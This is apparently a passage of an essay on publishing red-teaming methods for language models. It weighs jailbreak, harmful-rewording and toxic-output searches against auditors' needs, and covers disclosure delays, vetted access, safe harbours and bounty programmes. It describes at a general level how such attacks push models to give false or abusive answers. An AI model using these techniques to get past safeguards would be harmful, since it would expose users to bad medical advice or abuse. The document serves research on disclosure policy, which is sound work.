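Outsiders need the method to check a reported failure rate or find out whether a newer model does better. Without it, they have to rely on the developer, which has a commercial interest in the answer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that no company had published reproducible evaluations of how well its risk mitigations worked.

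They also credit outside researchers with finding many weaknesses, including safeguards that failed in less common languages and ways to remove safety training through developers' own customisation services. Public methods let more people look for such weaknesses and test fixes.

Too much caution also has drawbacks. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers who are unsure what they may publish sometimes share results only with close contacts, so others can't reproduce the work and the public hears about problems late. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were put off such research altogether, so it can't show how common the problem is.

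### When publication helps attackers more

The main argument against release is that it makes misuse easier while the failure remains unfixed. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes judging a publication by comparing what it adds to attackers' abilities with what it adds to defenders'. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the method anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain most if publication prompts more people to work on a solution, and an effective solution exists and is easy to distribute.

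Software flaws usually meet those conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, automatic updates deliver it, and it removes the flaw. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and knew of no completely effective remedy except replacing the master-key system, one building at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, although they leave out the wider benefits of open science.

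That conclusion applies only partly to perturbation methods. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly concerned with AI as the attacker's tool, such as a model that writes fake news, whereas here the AI is the target. The problem resembles a software flaw in that the developer of a closed model can update it centrally, without customers having to do anything. But there is no faulty line of code to correct, and a fix for one wording may leave thousands of others that still cause the failure. People also tend to trust a fluent answer, so the social problem remains.

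The framework also helps decide what to release. Publication helps people most when they are skilled enough to use a method but not to invent it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Releasing code mostly helps the less skilled, since experts can rebuild a program from the paper. Releasing trained models helps people who can't afford the training. Coding assistants have probably made rebuilding a program much easier than it was in 2020, so withholding a simple one now achieves less.

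Researchers often defend publication by arguing that someone else will publish soon or that similar work is already available. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set both arguments aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their approach makes sense for future work, because otherwise each group could use the others as an excuse. It is less convincing when a similar tool is already public, because withholding the new one would inconvenience auditors while leaving attackers with much the same abilities.

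### Is another attack worth publishing?

An attack paper may not be worth writing even if it is harmless. In April 2025 Javier Rando argued on ICLR Blogposts, a site run by a machine learning conference, that most papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) no longer taught the field much, because researchers were competing for slightly higher success rates against known weaknesses. Rando would make exceptions for attacks that break a defence its creators claim is robust, reveal a new kind of weakness, or cover a new kind of system. A role-playing attack that only introduces a new fictional scenario would not be an exception.

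This argument is more about the work's value than its danger, but it affects the decision to publish because a paper with little value can't justify even a small risk. Rando also reports several replies from colleagues. One is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so Rando suggests asking outsiders early on. Another is that routine papers train newcomers and may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees but would rather those newcomers work on more promising problems.

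Some colleagues also thought the attacks were helping, because deployed systems had become harder to break. Rando attributes most of that progress to closed products with many layers of protection, which also make it harder for outsiders to measure the underlying model.

Auditors also have reason to want better attacks, because a weak search can make them badly underestimate the worst-case failure rate. That is a good reason to publish a search that finds many more failures, but not one that adds a few percentage points on the same test. Rando points out that researchers still use the original GCG, a gradient-guided attack, as their standard for comparison, rather than its slightly improved successors.

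### Between full release and none

A paper can report how often a model fails without including the program that found the failures. This prevents some misuse by people who can't rebuild the program, but auditors then have to write their own version. If their version is as weak as the gibberish search that Liang and colleagues ran for comparison, they could wrongly conclude that a model is robust.

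Researchers can publish the program but withhold the prompts that worked. This offers little protection when the search takes little computing, as with SECA. It offers more when one string works on many inputs or took a lot of computing to find. But without the prompts, auditors can't check whether a rewording kept the meaning, which is the weakest point of the hallucination studies. Publishing a random sample, minus any prompts that could cause serious harm, would preserve most of the benefit of publishing them all.

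**Delay after notice.** In computer security, researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days after reporting it, according to Longpre and colleagues. This delay slows auditors, and their results may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. It is most useful when the developer can fix the flaw in that time. If the only remedy is a new round of training that may not work, the failure will probably remain when the delay ends.

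If a method is held back, other people may build and release their own version. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own to show how easy it was.

Notice also has to reach the right developers. If Yu and colleagues had warned only the developer of the small Qwen model they trained their attacker against, the developers of the other models the attacker also worked on would have learned of the problem on publication day.

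**Vetted access.** Grover is a model built to write fake news so that others could study the threat. Its creators at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email, then released it openly several months later. Vetting keeps a method from casual misusers, but a small university group may not have time to judge the applications. Applicants without connections may also lose out. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes, and some applicants to such programmes never heard back.

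**Hosted testing.** The creators of an attack could keep it on their own server and run it on questions that auditors send in. This gives the creators the most control, but auditors can't inspect or adapt the program, and they have to show the host their questions, which a hospital could not easily do if the questions were based on patient records. Developers already host tests of their own safeguards. In 2025, for example, Anthropic gave selected testers early access to an unreleased system for blocking jailbreaks and offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many topics.

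### Protection for the people who test

Researchers can lose access to a model, or fear a lawsuit, before they have anything to release. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of service of the leading AI companies prohibited much of this research. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They proposed that companies make two commitments, known as safe harbours.

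Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The promise would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and under the copyright rules against bypassing technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect privacy, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period.

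Attackers could claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues answer that anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection, whoever they claimed to be. This works better for lawsuits, which come afterwards, than for account suspensions, which a company may have to decide on at once. They therefore suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and making them responsible for any misuse through their accounts. They also insist that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

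Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) urged US policymakers to support a safe harbour for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. OpenAI had extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the original proposal. But no major developer offered comprehensive protection by February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

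In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if a third party does (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026). The safe harbour covers tests of unintended outputs and robustness as well as attempts to get past safeguards, so it suits perturbation research much better than older rules about hacking.

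Companies can choose whether to adopt HackerOne's terms, and adopting them doesn't widen the list of products that a company allows people to test. HackerOne lists several recommendations that the terms follow, including those in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Under the terms, a company can't withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith.

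### What companies reward and what the law covers

Companies pay mostly for failures with severe consequences. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats all its biological safeguards, through a private programme that is now permanent. Its public safety programme, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A rewording that causes bad medical advice might meet the first condition but not the second, because retraining a model is not a discrete step.

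Anthropic accepts reports of safety issues from any user and runs bounties for flaws in its safeguards. Its disclosure policy requires researchers to give notice before they publish a vulnerability. According to CyberScoop, the company supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear how it would apply to a paper about typing errors or rewordings that cause a model to give wrong answers.

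US law gives researchers limited reassurance. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this "doesn’t necessarily apply to all AI research". A company's promise not to sue protects researchers only from that company's lawsuits, not from criminal charges.

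*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states, including measures that had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills don't make researchers liable for anything, but they don't give them a safe harbour either. They require large developers to reduce the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks, so developers may refuse more requests that look like hacking, even from people with permission to test a system. This is a prediction, and it matters much less for research on false or abusive answers.

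### Three methods compared

Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, and its main test is useful here too. The scale first considers how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A technique that takes them no further gets the lowest rating, whatever its other features. Otherwise, the rating is higher if the technique works on more tasks, takes less effort to use or is easier to obtain. Anthropic may also raise the rating if no fix is likely soon.

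One of its examples is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today it would get the lowest rating because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The table applies similar criteria to statistical tests like the one by Rauba and colleagues, rewording searches like SECA, and toxic-output searches like *EvoTox* or *ASTPrompter*. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

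| | Statistical test of given prompts | Search for harmful rewordings | Search for toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added capability | Very small | Moderate | Small for producing abuse, moderate for making a particular product produce it |
| Severity | Low | Usually low, but high for some medical or legal questions | Usually low, but higher for threats and abuse aimed at a person |
| Route to victims | None of its own | Shared prompts and staged outputs | Public chatbots and staged outputs |
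| Chance of a fix | Not applicable | Partial and slow | Better, because a filter can check replies |
| Value to auditors | High | High | High for products that talk to the public |
| Suggested release | Everything, at once | Code and a sample of prompts, after notice | Code after notice, with trained attackers and prompt lists on request |

The statistical test is the easiest case. It would be a poor guide for an attacker, and the main worry is that someone could use it to evade an audit. Grover raised a similar problem, since the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect. But auditors need to know exactly how a test works before they can trust its results, so restricting it would hinder them more than attackers.

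A search for harmful rewordings gives attackers a new kind of prompt, one that looks ordinary and passes filters that block gibberish. Its use to them is limited, because it works on a minority of questions and each success applies to a single question. Auditors, however, have few other ways to find out how badly a model can fail on a question that a real user might ask. Researchers should notify developers, which need not delay release if they do it when they submit the paper, since peer review takes months. For questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, they should leave the working prompts out of the public sample.

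The case for full release would be weaker if a search found a short, natural phrase that caused false answers to many different questions. The phrase itself would be dangerous to publish, because an attacker could put it in a shared prompt template without knowing what people would ask. Researchers could still publish the failure rates and let developers and vetted auditors test the phrase.

Methods that search for toxic output are of little use to someone who only wants abusive text, because they can write it themselves or use a model without safety training. They are more useful to someone who wants a company's chatbot to abuse its customers. A fix is more likely for toxic output than for hallucinations, because a filter can often recognise an insult from the reply alone but can't recognise a false answer without knowing the right one. The filter can also cover every conversation as soon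 as it is deployed, although it will make some mistakes.

Releasing a trained attacker such as *ASTPrompter*'s requires more care than releasing a search program. The attacker writes hostile text itself, and anyone who downloads it can use it without having to train one. Auditors can learn most of what they need from the code and from results on a fixed set of conversations, so developers could reasonably share the trained model only with people who explain what they want to test.
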